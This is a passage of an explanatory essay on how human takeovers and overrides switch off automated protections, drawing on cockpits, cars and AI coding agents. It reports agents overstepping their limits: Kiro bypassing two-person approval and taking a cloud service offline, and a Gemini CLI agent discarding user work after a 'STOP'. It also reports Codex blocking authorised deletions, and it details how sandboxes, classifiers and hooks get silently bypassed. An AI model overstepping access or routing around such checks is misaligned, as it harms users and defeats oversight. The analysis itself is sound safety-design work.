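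Training can fill such gaps if it makes people practise the rare case. In a NASA review of research on pilots, medical staff, air traffic controllers, drivers and athletes, Mumaw and colleagues recommend teaching how the automation behaves, then practising in a simulator and discussing what happened. They also recommend teaching crews to plan their work so that they have attention to spare at critical moments. They advise against training that just tells people to try harder, because concentration on a monitoring task can decline within 15 minutes. They found no evidence for the popular idea that experts scan the whole cockpit in an ideal pattern that others could learn.

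So training can teach Mira that taking over stops the scan, but it can't ensure that she remembers this while hurrying to correct a date. Boeing started with training partly because, as Mumaw said in 2000, new cockpit displays would take longer to introduce. A software company can change a label in its next update, so it has less reason to rely on training.

### Do sounds, vibration or forced acknowledgement work better?

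Sounds and vibrations get people's attention better than visual signals do. In a 1999 simulator study, Sklar and Sarter alerted pilots to mode changes with a visual signal, a vibration, or both. Pilots detected more of the unexpected changes, and responded faster, when the signal included vibration, even when they were busy with a visual task. In 2019, Zhang and colleagues combined the results of 129 studies and found that car drivers took over sooner after a sound or vibration than after a purely visual request or no request.

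A faster response doesn't prove that the person understands what has changed, and even a loud alarm can fail. Mumaw and Billman describe crashes in which disoriented pilots kept pushing the nose down while an automatic voice called out "terrain", sometimes for as long as ten seconds. People also switch off alerts that sound too often. One driver Perry and Ammari interviewed had disabled her car's lane warnings because they kept going off where the lane layout led drivers to cut corners.

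There is less evidence for forced acknowledgement. In the watch-mode study, participants tended to let the agent carry on, but they almost always examined its action when it explicitly asked them to confirm, for example before placing an order. However, supervisors still made the wrong choice in many of the tasks where Operator would stop to ask, and in the infusion-pump logs, nurses overrode most soft-limit warnings. An acknowledgement is more likely to work if it is rare and names the protection that has stopped.

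The timing of a reminder matters too. The NASA review recommends tying reminders to events, such as a new phase of flight, because pilots don't reliably remember checks without them. A takeover and pressing Send are both events of this kind. A reminder at Send would probably help Mira more than one at the takeover, because by the time she presses Send she might have forgotten a message she dismissed ten minutes earlier.

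### How far this applies to office software

The numbers from cockpits and cars don't transfer to an office. A driver who needs 35 seconds to recover may crash before then, but Mira can leave a draft open for an hour. Unlike a pilot, she also doesn't have to fly an aircraft while she reads a warning, so an office worker should find it easier to notice a lost protection.

Other differences make a lost protection harder to notice in an office than in a cockpit. Airline pilots train for their aircraft and take regular tests, while most office workers get no training in an agent's modes, which may change with the next update. A pilot who loses speed protection can see the speed falling, but Mira would see nothing unusual after sending the price list and might learn of the leak weeks later from an angry customer. Sound and vibration are also less promising as warnings in an office, where many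 people mute their computers and already receive many notifications.

The difficulty of noticing that something has stopped probably carries over, because it doesn't depend on speed or danger. The problem of knowing a mode's name but not what the mode does probably carries over too. A software company could measure both cheaply by giving volunteers an agent's draft with a confidential line planted in it, switching off the scan when they take over, and counting how many send the message. Asking them afterwards what they thought was checking the message would show whether they had missed the change of mode or misunderstood it.

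## Where do AI agents have the same weakness?

AI agents have the same weakness at several points where a person can step in. When someone approves or edits an action, types a command or changes a setting, some guardrails may keep running while others stop, and products differ on which. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, a command the user types normally runs outside the sandbox, the barrier that confines the agent's own commands. In Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, the sandbox settings still apply to commands the user types. Both companies document this behavior, but a developer who uses both products has to remember the difference.

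### From the model's request to its effect

A language model cannot delete a file or send a message on its own. It has to write a tool call, a structured request that names a tool and its inputs. If a developer asks an agent to clear out old log files, for example, the tool might be the command line and the input a command to delete a folder. The program around the model checks whether the request is allowed and, if so, runs the command and returns the output to the model.

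The first guardrail is the model's training, which may lead it to refuse to write a dangerous command. But OpenAI also optimises Codex's main agent to complete the user's task, and acknowledges that this creates pressure to treat an approval step as another obstacle. Codex can therefore send requests for extra access to a separate reviewer agent, which only has to decide whether to approve them.

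The program around the model adds permission rules and hooks. A rule can allow a type of action, deny it or require approval for it. A hook can run any check the developer writes, and Anthropic recommends hooks for things that must always happen, because a hook doesn't rely on the model to do them. A classifier, here a second model that judges proposed actions, can handle cases that fixed rules don't cover. Some monitors check the results of actions. For example, Anthropic scans tool results for suspicious content before Claude, the model in Claude Code, reads them.

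The sandbox comes last and limits which files and network addresses a running command can reach. In Codex, the operating system enforces those limits, according to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*. If a command tries to write outside the permitted folders, the sandbox stops it whether the model made a mistake or an attacker tricked it.

The order of the checks matters because an early one can settle a request before later ones run. Anthropic's kit for developers who build agents lists six steps: hooks, deny rules, rules that require approval, the permission mode, allow rules, and finally a callback. The callback is a function in the developer's program that settles any request the earlier steps didn't, often by asking a person.

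A person's action can join this path at any point, and it goes through only the guardrails after that point. A tool call a person approves has already passed the early checks. A command a person types may skip every guardrail before the sandbox, and sometimes the sandbox too. Changing the mode changes the path for every later action.

| What the person does | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Approves one action | Hooks and deny rules have already checked it; the classifier usually has not | The action may leave the sandbox |
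| Approves a type of action permanently | Hooks and deny rules still run; most matching actions skip the classifier | Matching commands run outside the sandbox without a prompt, unless a stricter rule applies |
| Types a command | It normally runs outside the sandbox | Approval and sandbox settings apply |
| Changes the mode | Deny rules stay; the classifier runs only in some modes | Approvals and sandbox can change separately; full access removes both |
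| Continues a long or resumed session | A limit stated in chat can disappear; deny rules stay | Earlier approvals carry over |

### Approving an action

In Claude Code, either the person or the classifier usually reviews an action, but not both. New sessions now start by default in auto mode, where the classifier reviews risky actions. In Manual mode, the person gets a prompt instead.

Anthropic lists dozens of actions that the classifier blocks by default. One is pushing secrets, such as passwords, to a public repository, where pushing means uploading code changes to a shared copy. In Anthropic's example of Manual mode, the prompt for a shell command shows the command and a short description of it. A developer who approves a push may therefore see an ordinary command and miss the password inside one of the files. Mira made much the same mistake when she checked the delivery date and sent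 the price list.

This doesn't make auto mode safer overall. A developer may have information that the classifier can't access, and Anthropic warns against using auto mode as a substitute for review on sensitive operations. But a developer who switches to Manual mode to supervise more closely replaces the classifier's checks with their own, and may believe that both are active.

Codex has a similar arrangement. It works inside a sandbox and, by default, asks the user before going beyond it. The user can send eligible requests to a reviewer agent instead. OpenAI explains that this agent does not run for actions the sandbox already allows. The sandbox's limits therefore also determine what gets reviewed.

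An approval can also remove more limits than the person meant it to. Bolin, in *feat*, a note attached to a change in Codex's code, describes such a gap in one way of running scripts. An approval could tell the program to run a command again, but it could not carry the sandbox limits that should still have applied. Scripts with declared limits could lose them on the second run, or when the program reused an approval from earlier in the session. The change lets an approval carry those limits through to execution. Bolin mentions no harm from the gap.

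### Approving it permanently

Many products let the user permanently approve a type of action, which saves time but can switch off checks the user doesn't know about. According to OpenAI, a command that matches a permanent "allow" rule in Codex runs outside the sandbox and without a prompt. If several rules match, Codex applies the strictest, so an administrator can still forbid a command that a user has allowed.

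In Anthropic's developer kit, an allow rule can bypass a check placed in the callback. Suppose a company uses the callback to scan for confidential data, and somebody later adds the mail tool to the list of approved tools. The allow rule then approves each mail request before it reaches the callback, so the scan no longer runs. Anthropic tells developers that such checks are "silently bypassed" and recommends putting them in a hook, which still runs. The TypeScript version of the kit now warns about two configurations that cause this, but not about allow rules from settings files.

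An approval can also cover more than the action the user reviewed. Strands Agents' *Human in the Loop*, the guide to another agent framework, describes an optional "trust" answer that approves the current call and skips the prompt for every later call to the same tool in that session. A user who answers "trust" when the agent asks to delete a folder of old logs has also approved deleting folders that the agent has not yet proposed.

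Claude Code's auto mode treats approvals given in conversation more narrowly. The user has to name both the action and what makes it dangerous, such as the branch that a forced push would overwrite. The approval then covers only that one action, unless the user clearly makes it a standing approval. The user has to be more specific, but this ties the approval to something the user has considered.

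### Editing a proposed action

If a reviewer edits an agent's action instead of just approving it, the action that runs is no longer the one that earlier checks examined. LangChain, which makes a framework for building agents, lets a reviewer approve a tool call, edit it, reject it, or answer in the tool's place. LangChain gives the example of changing an email's recipient before it goes out.

A check on recipients might examine the model's original call and approve a colleague's address. If the reviewer then replaces it with a customer's address, the check never sees the new address. An edit can also change which tool runs, as LangChain notes, so a call to save a draft could become a call to send it.

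Where a developer places a check determines whether it covers the edit. According to LangChain, its review step comes after the model produces its request and before the tool runs. Developers can add checks at other points, and skills.sh's *langchain-middleware*, a guide to the framework, lists one that wraps around the tool call itself. A check there could examine the final version of the call. A company that uses the review step should test whether its policy applies again to an edited call, particularly if the edit changes which tool is called.

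Edits can also be hard to spot afterwards. If a reviewer rejects a call or answers in the tool's place, the framework marks the resulting message as a human decision, but LangChain says it does not mark the tool's output after an approval or an edit. A monitor that reads only those outputs could not tell that a person had changed the request.

Claude Code is stricter in a related case. If a hook changes an action's inputs after Anthropic's server has reviewed the action, Claude Code can deny it because the review no longer matches. This rule covers edits made by a program, but the same reasoning applies to edits made by a person.

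### Taking over the terminal or the browser

Coding agents usually run in a terminal, a window for typing commands, and the user can take over by typing one. In Claude Code, a line that starts with an exclamation mark runs as a command without Claude interpreting or approving it. Anthropic says these commands run outside the sandbox even when sandboxing is on, except in certain sessions with a stricter setting. In its description of this shell mode, Anthropic does not say whether hooks and deny rules check typed commands. They probably don't, because Anthropic describes those checks as applying when Claude requests a tool.

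Codex also lets users run a command by typing an exclamation mark before it, but according to OpenAI's *Codex CLI features*, the user's approval and sandbox settings still apply. *Shell Mode*, the guide to the equivalent feature in Cursor, a third coding agent, also describes safety checks on commands the user types. So a company can offer this feature without dropping its protections.

Anthropic has a good argument for its choice. A developer could run the same command in a separate terminal window, with no agent involved, and a sandbox that got in the way would only push people to do that. This argument is stronger when the developer wrote the command than when the agent did. If Claude Code refuses a dangerous deletion, Anthropic suggests that the user read the whole command and run it in a shell. A user who reads it carefully is deliberately overriding the safeguards, but one who copies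 it to get on with the job is running the agent's command without them.

A user can also enter shell mode without thinking about it. Pasting text that begins with an exclamation mark into an empty prompt switches the mode automatically, so the text is no longer treated as a message to Claude.

Agents differ in what they record when a person takes over the browser or desktop. OpenAI's browser agent stopped taking screenshots during a takeover, but Bytebot takes one for every action, and its guide warns users not to enter anything they don't want captured. A monitor could examine these screenshots, but the guide doesn't mention any monitor, permission rule or other guardrail that checks what the person does. A buyer would have to ask or test to find out whether one exists.

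Bytebot also lets the user control the same desktop outside a task, through a separate tab for installing programs and logging in to websites. Nothing done there is recorded. This is sensible for passwords, but it means that whether a click is recorded depends on whether the user makes it during a task or in the separate tab.

Bytebot can switch to takeover mode without the user asking, when the agent marks a task as needing help. The software then notifies the user. If the user leaves the task page while in control, the task stays in takeover mode. A protection that runs only while the agent is in control could then stay off for hours after the user leaves.

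### Changing the permission mode

Claude Code users switch modes by pressing Shift and Tab, and the status bar shows the current mode. Deny rules apply in every mode. No mode automatically approves a recognised attempt to delete the user's home folder, although users can turn off the approval prompt for this in the least protected mode.

Other protections change in ways that the mode's name doesn't indicate. Suppose a developer has a rule that allows every shell command. Auto mode suspends that rule so that the classifier can review commands, and Claude Code restores it when the developer leaves auto mode. If the developer switches to Manual mode to check each command personally, most shell commands can then run without classifier review or a prompt, even though the status bar correctly shows that Manual mode is on.

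This affects only people who have such a rule. Anthropic documents both facts, but it is easy to miss how they combine, and the effect is the opposite of what the developer wanted.

Plan mode is another example. It normally lets Claude research and propose changes but blocks edits until the user approves the plan. In a terminal session that the user started with the least protected mode available, plan mode keeps its name, but Claude Code does not enforce the block. Claude is still instructed not to edit, but if it tries, the edit runs without asking the user for approval.

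The Shift+Tab key combination can itself cause a mode error. Pressing it when no prompt is open leaves plan mode. If Claude Code is waiting for the user to approve a plan, pressing it approves the plan, and the agent starts editing.

Anthropic has addressed the risk of a user changing mode while the classifier is still reviewing an action. If the new mode would not have sent that action to the classifier, Claude Code discards the verdict. It then prompts the user, or denies the action if the new mode doesn't allow prompts.

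Codex has separate settings for what the agent can do, which the sandbox determines, and when it must ask for approval. A user who is tired of prompts can turn them off and keep the sandbox. This arrangement is clearer, but the "full access" option removes both protections and also changes how Codex searches the web. Codex normally searches a stored copy, which reduces exposure to pages that contain planted instructions. Under full access, it searches live pages unless the user has chosen otherwise. Someone who turned on full access to let the agent edit files in another folder might not expect it to affect web searches.

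An organisation can stop individual users from removing an agent's sandbox. OpenAI gives the example of a company policy that permits only sandboxed modes, so the sandbox stays on whichever mode a user picks.

### Stopping and resuming

A resumed Codex session keeps the earlier conversation, plan and approvals. This is convenient after a lunch break, but after a week the user may not remember what they approved, and the files may have changed.

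Claude Code's auto mode can also lose a restriction set by the user. If a user writes "don't push", the classifier treats this as a boundary and blocks pushes. But it finds the boundary by rereading the conversation each time, and Claude Code shortens long conversations to save space. If the shortened version leaves out that message, the boundary no longer applies. Anthropic recommends a deny rule for anyone who needs a guarantee.

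A developer who gives an AI agent a limit in the morning and relies on it in the afternoon has no obvious way to tell that the limit is no longer in effect, because no one took over or changed the mode.

### Yan's 30 episodes

Yan's study of Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI describes problems that some users ran into. Yan collected 1,161 public issues (problem reports on the code-hosting site GitHub) and ranked them with a script. The study records decisions to include or exclude 106 of them. Of these, 28 met the criteria, and they yielded 30 episodes because one issue contained three people's accounts.

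| What went wrong | Episodes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The control existed, but the user could not see what it covered or what enforced it | 17 | Safety rules for a subfolder loaded only when the agent used one particular tool |
| The user relied on a written instruction as if software enforced it | 5 | An agent told to show old notes before deleting them deleted thousands of current ones |
| The user did not know that the agent or tool could do something | 5 | The user's sign-in email address ended up in ten saved code changes |
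| The user understood the control correctly, but it failed | 3 | A schedule limited to 17 runs started 116, by the user's count |

The subfolder case shows how a change of mode can disable a seemingly unrelated protection. A Claude Code user kept safety rules in files in some of a project's subfolders. The rules loaded when the agent opened a file with its dedicated reading tool. In auto mode, the agent had instructions to prefer shell commands for reading and writing, so it bypassed that tool and the rules never loaded. One command corrupted a document by inserting an invisible character. The user noticed days later, after the damage had reached the backups.

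The "demo mode" for screen sharing caused a wider loss because for three days it silently switched off hooks, the checks that are supposed to always run. A team that puts its most important check in a hook still needs a way to confirm that the hook ran.

Telling an agent to stop can go wrong too. A Gemini CLI user typed "STOP" when the agent began making unrequested edits. The agent stopped editing, then ran a command to undo its changes without checking whether the command would also erase the user's unsaved work. Only the user's report supports this account, but it fits how such agents work. Typing "STOP" sends the model another message, and the model may respond with another action. In Claude Code's auto mode, a classifier now blocks several commands that would discard unsaved changes, which can protect the user's work when a stop message doesn't.

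Other users found that their intervention changed nothing. One pressed Continue after a safety block in Codex's desktop app, and the logs show 15 identical terminations. Another opened an interrupted session and found an old checkpoint in place of newer work. That user did not press Continue, because doing so might have repeated steps that had already had real effects.

Guardrails also stopped authorised actions in three episodes. The Codex users who could not delete files despite having full access saw only the message "blocked by policy". They could not approve the deletion because they had turned off the approval prompt. So a change of mode can remove users' way to override a guardrail while leaving the guardrail in force.

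Blocking the third action is easier to defend. A user had agreed to a review, but the agreement reached Codex through the output of another task, and Codex rejected it. Text in a task's output could come from anyone, including an attacker, so a cautious design should not treat it as consent. The fault was that the user could not recover the refused request and approve it directly.

### How much Yan's study can show

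No report described the user noticing a problem before the action began. Users noticed during the action in 9 episodes, shortly afterwards in 5, and only after damage had occurred in 16. They contained the problem fully in 6 episodes, partly in 8, and not at all in 8. In the remaining 8, the user did not try to contain it or the outcome is unknown.

The zero is less striking because the study only included episodes in which an agent's action, or a change in the state of its controls, had real consequences. A user who spotted the problem in time and cancelled would rarely have produced such an episode, and might not have filed a report. The study therefore can't show how often people notice in time.

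The comparison of 17 with 3 has similar limits. Yan chose and coded the cases alone, and did not do a planned second round of coding to check for consistency. About 500 promising reports remained unread, and each new batch was still turning up new kinds of technical fault. In 12 of the 30 episodes, the explanation of what went wrong rests on the user's account alone. In 14, somebody reproduced the problem or ran a controlled comparison, and in the other 4, source code or a maintainer confirmed the explanation.

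Yan also did not count how many episodes began with a person intervening. The demo mode and the interrupted session did, but in many others the agent was working and no one had intervened. The study supports the claim that users often can't see what a guardrail covers, but it offers only a handful of examples of a human intervention switching one off.

### What a larger collection adds

Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, took a broader approach. They started with 3,754 records in two public databases of AI incidents and kept 695 in which something went wrong between an agent and the people using or encountering it. They sorted these into 12 types of failure, grouped by whether the failure arose during the interaction, when the agent was wrong, or over time.

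Two of the types are relevant here: "no timely intervention" and "intervention or handoff failure". The researchers began with a single category for problems with human intervention, then split it because the incidents differed in what the user could have done. The distinction is useful for designers because a better stop button might help someone who had no chance to step in, but would not help someone like Mira, who stepped in easily and lost a protection by doing so.

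All 12 types occurred both when people took part in each step and when the agent worked largely alone. This suggests that a company can't avoid such failures just by keeping a person closely involved. Close involvement may still prevent some failures, but the databases wouldn't show this because they contain only incidents that happened.

In one of their cases, Amazon's coding agent Kiro was assigned to fix a bug and inherited an engineer's elevated access. It bypassed the rule that two people must approve changes to live systems, and it took a cloud service in mainland China offline for about 13 hours. A check that depends on who is acting can therefore fail when an agent has a person's access, as well as when a person takes over from an agent and escapes the checks meant for it.

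The collection is large but incomplete. The researchers checked a sample of 280 records that their search had passed over and found 23 that belonged in the study. If that sample is representative, the search missed roughly 230 incidents. None of the 23 needed a new category, so the list of failure types looks more reliable than any count based on it. Wang and colleagues also point out that incident reports seldom describe the interaction in detail, and that safety benchmarks for agents fix the user's role in advance. A benchmark that never includes a human takeover cannot show whether a takeover stops a guardrail from working.

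### When people want to step in

People seem to want control most when an action becomes visible to others and hard to undo. Pochampally, An and Chen (2026), in *Assistant or Actor?*, had 20 computer science students complete five everyday tasks with OpenClaw, an agent that can read files, run commands and send messages. After each task, the students rated their trust in the agent and how much they wanted it to ask before acting, on scales from 1 to 5.

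Students' trust dropped most sharply, to an average of 3.10, when the agent's task was to email a professor. Their wish to approve the agent's action was also strongest there, at 4.65. Checking that an assignment was ready to submit did not have the same effect, although the researchers rated its stakes higher. In that task, the students could verify the agent's answer before anything happened. They also disliked the agent acting without showing them first, even when they rated the result as successful, a reaction the researchers call delegation regret.

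The study is small, and only one task involved contacting another person, so it can't separate the effect of an irreversible action from the awkwardness of writing to a professor. It also measured what students wanted rather than what they would do, and after a week of prompts some might have started clicking through them. Anthropic gives this "approval fatigue" as one reason for using a sandbox, which lets safe commands run without approval.

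Still, if many people want to take over at sending more than at any other step, that adds to the risk, because sending is the last chance for a guardrail to catch a mistake. Mira took over at that point. A product that drops its scan when the user takes control will tend to drop it for the messages users care about most.

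## When should a person be able to override a protection?

A person should usually be able to override a protection that might be wrong, as long as the override removes only the check that is blocking the action. But people make mistakes too, sometimes just when they feel sure the machine is wrong. Aircraft manufacturers have disagreed about this for decades, and airlines fly both of the resulting designs.

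### Hard limits and soft limits

On an Airbus, the computers' limits take priority over the pilot's commands. In Normal Law, the usual set of flight control rules, the computers limit bank, pitch, speed, the load on the structure, and the angle of attack, which is the angle at which the wing meets the air, according to Airbus' *Safety innovation 7 flight envelope protection* (2023). A pilot who pulls the stick all the way back gets only as much as the limits allow.

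On Boeing's 777, the pilot's command takes priority. *Boeing B-777* (Bartley, 2001) contrasts "envelope limiting", which stops a pilot from going beyond a limit, with the 777's "envelope protection", which only discourages it. If a pilot banks too steeply, a motor pushes back on the control wheel, but the pilot can push harder than the motor and hold the steeper bank.

Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Bubble of Protection* (1999) presents the best arguments on each side. Ron Rogers, an A320 pilot who worked for the pilots' union, wanted an override. Airbus limits the load to 2.5 g, or two and a half times the aircraft's weight, but the structure has a 50% safety margin. A pilot about to hit a mountain would rather risk bending the aircraft. Rogers proposed a button on the stick that could be pressed twice, each time allowing another half g.

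Supporters of an override pointed to a China Airlines Boeing 747 that fell from 40,000 to 9,000 feet over the Pacific in 1985. During the recovery the load reached 5 g, which tore off parts of the tail, but the crew landed safely in San Francisco. The plane still had 9,000 feet to spare, so a gentler pull might also have worked, and the case doesn't prove that the crew needed 5 g.

John Lauber, who headed an Airbus safety office, replied that an Airbus would not have entered that dive. The 747's autopilot had held altitude as the speed fell, then reached its limits and disconnected. An Airbus A340 would have given up altitude to keep its speed. Lauber also argued that hard limits help an ordinary pilot get the most out of the aircraft. A pilot facing a hillside can pull the stick all the way back without worrying about a stall, while the computers hold the best angle and add full thrust.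 He thought an override button might turn a near-stall into a stall, and he knew of no data to base training for it on.

At low speed, the physics supports Lauber. A wing's maximum lift grows with the square of the speed, and at the stall speed it equals the aircraft's weight, or 1 g. At 1.3 times the stall speed, typical of a landing approach, the wing can produce at most about 1.7 g (1.3²), so a button that permits 3 g would be useless. The wing can reach 3 g only above about 1.7 times the stall speed, so the button might help a pilot descending fast towards high ground.

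Airbus reports 89% fewer loss-of-control accidents for the latest generations of airliners, which have envelope protection. This is evidence for having protections, although newer aircraft are better in other ways too. It doesn't show that pilots should be unable to override them, because Airbus also counts the Boeing 777 and 787 as aircraft with envelope protection, and their pilots can override it.

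### When the automation was wrong

On 7 October 2008, Qantas Flight 72, an Airbus A330, was cruising off Western Australia when one of its three air data units began sending false values. *In-flight upset* (2011), the Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB) report, explains that the flight control computers normally dealt with a false angle of attack by using a remembered value for 1.2 seconds. They could not handle false values 1.2 seconds apart, and pitched the nose down. The captain pulled back immediately, but according to the ATSB, the aircraft did not respond for about two seconds. The dive threw people against the ceiling and injured at least 119 of the 315 on board.

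An override button would probably not have prevented those injuries. The computers' command lasted less than two seconds, and no message had warned the crew of a problem with the flight controls. A button might have prevented a second, milder dive nearly three minutes later, if the crew had known which function to switch off. The ATSB found no other dive of this kind in more than 28 million flight hours on the A330 and A340. Airbus redesigned the software. Because the fault was so rare, a few mistaken uses of an override could have done more harm than the fault did.

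An override would have been more useful on an A321 that left Bilbao in November 2014. Germany's accident investigation bureau, the BFU (2015), reports that two of the aircraft's three angle-of-attack sensors froze during the climb. Because the two frozen sensors gave matching readings, the computers rejected the third. When the co-pilot disconnected the autopilot, the stall protection lowered the nose, and the aircraft was soon descending at 4,000 feet a minute. The commander stopped the descent by pulling the stick fully back, and then had to keep it more than halfway back for most of an hour. Technicians on the ground finally suggested, by text message, that the crew turn off an air data unit. Turning it off put the aircraft into Alternate Law, which has fewer protections, and the false stall protection stopped.

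These pilots could override the protection by cutting off its data, but this also removed other limits. Airbus soon told all A320-family operators to use a similar procedure if such a descent happened again, and warned that even pulling the stick fully back might not stop it.

Pilots near the ground have no time for that procedure. RVS's *IB 1456 hard landing, A320, Bilbao airport, Spain, February 2001* describes a crew who tried to break off a landing in strong gusts. The stall protection lowered the nose, and the aircraft hit the runway so hard that it was not worth repairing. According to *A320, Bilbao Spain, 2001*, the actual angle of attack was not abnormal, but the software had acted on a prediction. The accident weakens Lauber's claim that a pilot in trouble near the ground can simply pull back and rely on the computers.

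The Boeing 737 MAX had an automatic function, MCAS, that pilots could override, and two crews still lost control. MCAS lowered the nose at high angles of attack so that the control column would feel as heavy as the regulations require. The FAA (2020) explains that a false reading from a single sensor could trigger it. Pilots could counter it with the electric trim switch, which adjusts the tail, but five seconds after they released the switch, MCAS could push the nose down again. Each push moved the tail further, until the pilots could no longer hold the nose up with the column.

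The crashes of Lion Air Flight 610 in 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 in 2019 killed 346 people. Fortune (2018) reports that the Lion Air pilots repeatedly used trim to counter MCAS and kept the aircraft fairly stable until about the last 30 seconds. SKYbrary's *B38M, en-route south east of Addis Ababa Ethiopia, 2019* reports that MCAS pushed the nose down four times on the Ethiopian flight.

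Pilots could also stop MCAS permanently by turning off the electric trim with the cutout switches. Bellamy (2019) writes that Boeing relied on trimming and the cutout when it rated an unintended activation as "Major", which spared it further analysis. The rating assumed that pilots would react quickly, but in a 2012 simulator test one pilot took more than ten seconds to respond and judged the result catastrophic, according to the SCSC, a British club for safety engineers. AirInsight's summary of the Indonesian investigation adds that the crew first countered MCAS with the control column, so their slower use of the trim switch was understandable. The simulator tests behind the rating had also never let MCAS move the tail by its full 2.5 degrees.

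Boeing's redesign made pilots less dependent on an override. MCAS now compares readings from two angle-of-attack sensors and does not act if they differ by more than 5.5 degrees. It can push the nose down only once each time the angle of attack becomes high. It also stops while pilots can still counter it just by pulling back on the column, which they can do even if they have never heard of MCAS.

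In all these cases, the automation lowered the nose itself rather than only blocking a pilot's command. Automation that can act this way should always leave the person enough control to counter it. A protection that only blocks commands, such as a scan that holds back an email, is less likely to create a new danger, so the case for letting people override it depends more on the harm that waiting would cause.

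### Should control be shared or traded?

The MAX pilots and MCAS were moving the tail in opposite directions. De Winter and colleagues disagree among themselves about whether a driver and a car's automation should act at the same time or take turns.

Abbink argues for sharing control between the driver and the automation. The automation applies a gentle force to the steering wheel, which lets the driver feel what it is doing. The driver can follow or resist this force without switching the automation off. In one simulator study, the automation failed just before a curve without alerting the driver. Drivers who shared the steering stayed on the road, while those who had handed it over drove off the road.

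De Winter argues for trading control between driver and system rather than sharing it. He points out that shared steering has brought only small improvements in routine driving. In one study it reduced the average distance from the centre of a narrow lane from 8.7 to 7.4 centimetres, but drivers also went faster, at 113 km/h instead of 106. The steering forces can also be too faint to feel, which leaves drivers unsure whether the system is on.

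De Winter uses another simulator study to estimate the collisions in 1,000 emergencies where a car must swerve, assuming that the automation steers correctly 99% of the time. He gets 10 collisions if the automation steers alone, 55 if it shares the wheel and guides the driver strongly, and 228 if it guides the driver weakly. The large advantage of letting the automation steer alone depends on the assumed 99% reliability.

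Petermeijer prefers trading control in simple surroundings, where the car can warn the driver early or bring itself to safety, and sharing it in complex ones, where the car may fail without warning. On a test track, he and others had a car steer close to a parked car as it passed. Drivers preferred correcting the steering under shared control to taking over completely, even though they had to push against the wheel.

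Trading control leaves fewer states in which responsibility is unclear than sharing it does. When a person and a machine take turns at a task, responsibility is unclear only during the handover, whereas when they share the task, any movement may come from either or both. Abbink accepts part of this point, since he would switch to trading once manufacturers take responsibility for what their automation does. But trading keeps responsibility clear only if the person takes over a whole task. If steering, speed and braking are each handed over separately, there are eight combinations of who controls what, and a driver may lose track of which one is active.

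The handover also needs to be clear. The ATSB describes a flight on which the captain took hold of the controls five or six seconds before announcing that he had control. Before he had finished taking over, his nose-up input added to the first officer's, and the aircraft exceeded its load limit.

Clear responsibility does not guarantee safety. A driver with two seconds to avoid a crash is better off with both hands already on the wheel, even if that makes it harder for investigators to tell whether the driver or the system was steering.

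### Stopping and doing more

Whether a protection should block a person's command depends partly on whether the command is for the machine to do less or more. Stopping a payment by mistake usually causes some delay, but making one by mistake can lose money permanently. A protection can therefore check a command to do more, such as paying, sending, accelerating or giving a larger dose. It should not delay a command to stop, especially since the automation that would have to approve the stop may itself be faulty.

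This helps with the dispute between Rogers and Lauber. Rogers's button would let a pilot command more than the limit allows, so the designer can reasonably restrict it. The A321 pilots wanted the automation to stop pushing the nose down, and stopping it should not have taken an hour and a technician's help.

The name of a control can be misleading. Switching off an email scan lets more messages go out, so it is a command to do more, even though it sounds like stopping something. The cutout switches on the Boeing 737 MAX, by contrast, stopped a motor.

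Stall protection is harder to classify because it both blocks a steeper angle and lowers the nose. A pilot who stops it from lowering the nose may have correctly identified a faulty sensor or may have mistaken a real stall for a false alarm. The stall warning and every protection the pilot has not objected to should therefore stay on. The MAX's cutout switches did not meet this standard because they also disabled the pilots' electric trim, so the pilots had to move the tail by hand.

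### When stopping is dangerous

Some tasks are unsafe to stop at certain moments. A car that stops suddenly in a fast lane may get hit from behind. A program that moves money between accounts may halt after taking it from one and before adding it to the other. For such tasks, a stop command should end the task by the quickest safe route, which the designer has to prepare in advance.

| Task | Effect of halting immediately | What "stop" should do |
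|---|---|---|
| Deleting old files | The remaining files survive | Halt immediately |
| Driving in a fast lane | The car blocks traffic | Slow down at once and pull over |
| Moving money between accounts | The money is in neither account | Start no new transfers and undo the unfinished one |
| Giving a drug that keeps up blood pressure | The patient's blood pressure may collapse | Cancel any planned increase and hold a safe rate until staff take over |

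Databases handle interruptions well by letting a program group several changes into a transaction, which takes effect either completely or not at all. If the user stops the program halfway through, the database discards the unfinished changes. But a database can't undo actions outside it, such as sending an email. If a program can't undo a step or finish it safely after a stop command, it should ask for approval before starting that step.

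The protection may therefore influence how the machine stops, but not whether it stops. The machine should also start responding immediately, so the person can tell the command worked. For example, a car can start slowing down before it finds a place to pull over, and a program can show that it is undoing the last change.

The planned way of stopping safely may depend on the faulty part. For example, a car that has misread the road can't be relied on to find the shoulder. The person then needs a more forceful way to stop it, such as a brake pedal that works whatever the software is doing. Some people will use the pedal wrongly and stop in a traffic lane. That is dangerous, but being unable to stop a car that is steering towards a wall is worse.

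### What a sound override requires

An override that lets a person do more should be limited to one protection and one action. The A321's crew had to give up several protections to escape one, and the override at Vanderbilt gave a nurse access to drugs that no pharmacist had approved for her patient. The 777 does this better, because a pilot who uses the control wheel to exceed the bank limit leaves the other protections in place. Mira, the sales manager, should be offered the option "send this message to this customer although it contains prices", not "turn off scanning".

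The override should also expire. Permission to send one message should end once the message is sent, or as soon as somebody changes the text or the recipient. A command to stop, however, should last until the person withdraws it or its cause has gone. On the MAX, the pilots' correction expired after five seconds although the false sensor reading continued. Boeing's redesign prevents MCAS from acting again until the angle of attack has returned to a low value.

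Other people need to be able to see that somebody has used an override. The day before the Lion Air crash, a different crew had the same fault on the same aircraft and solved it with the cutout switches. According to Anchorage Daily News' *Indonesia's devastating final report blames Boeing 737 MAX design, certification* (2019), the captain reported the warnings on his display but not the nose-down movements or the switches. Investigators considered this omission critical to why the engineer did not realise how serious the fault was. AVweb's *Lion Air* notes that the next crew did not know about it either. Because the override had worked so well, the aircraft seemed fit to fly. With an automatic record, the engineer and the next crew could have learned about the override without relying on the captain's report.

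If a mistake could cause grave harm, a second person should have to agree to the override. This helps only if the second person checks the facts independently. Two people who read the same misleading summary can make the same mistake, just as the two frozen sensors on the A321 gave matching wrong readings.

Some protections need no override. A hard limit on an infusion pump doesn't need one, because a nurse who has mistyped a dose can correct it. Such a limit is acceptable if it only blocks commands, if waiting does little harm, and if people have another way to do what they legitimately need to. The Codex users who could not delete their own files had no other way to do so within the program.

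### Delay, habituation and emergencies

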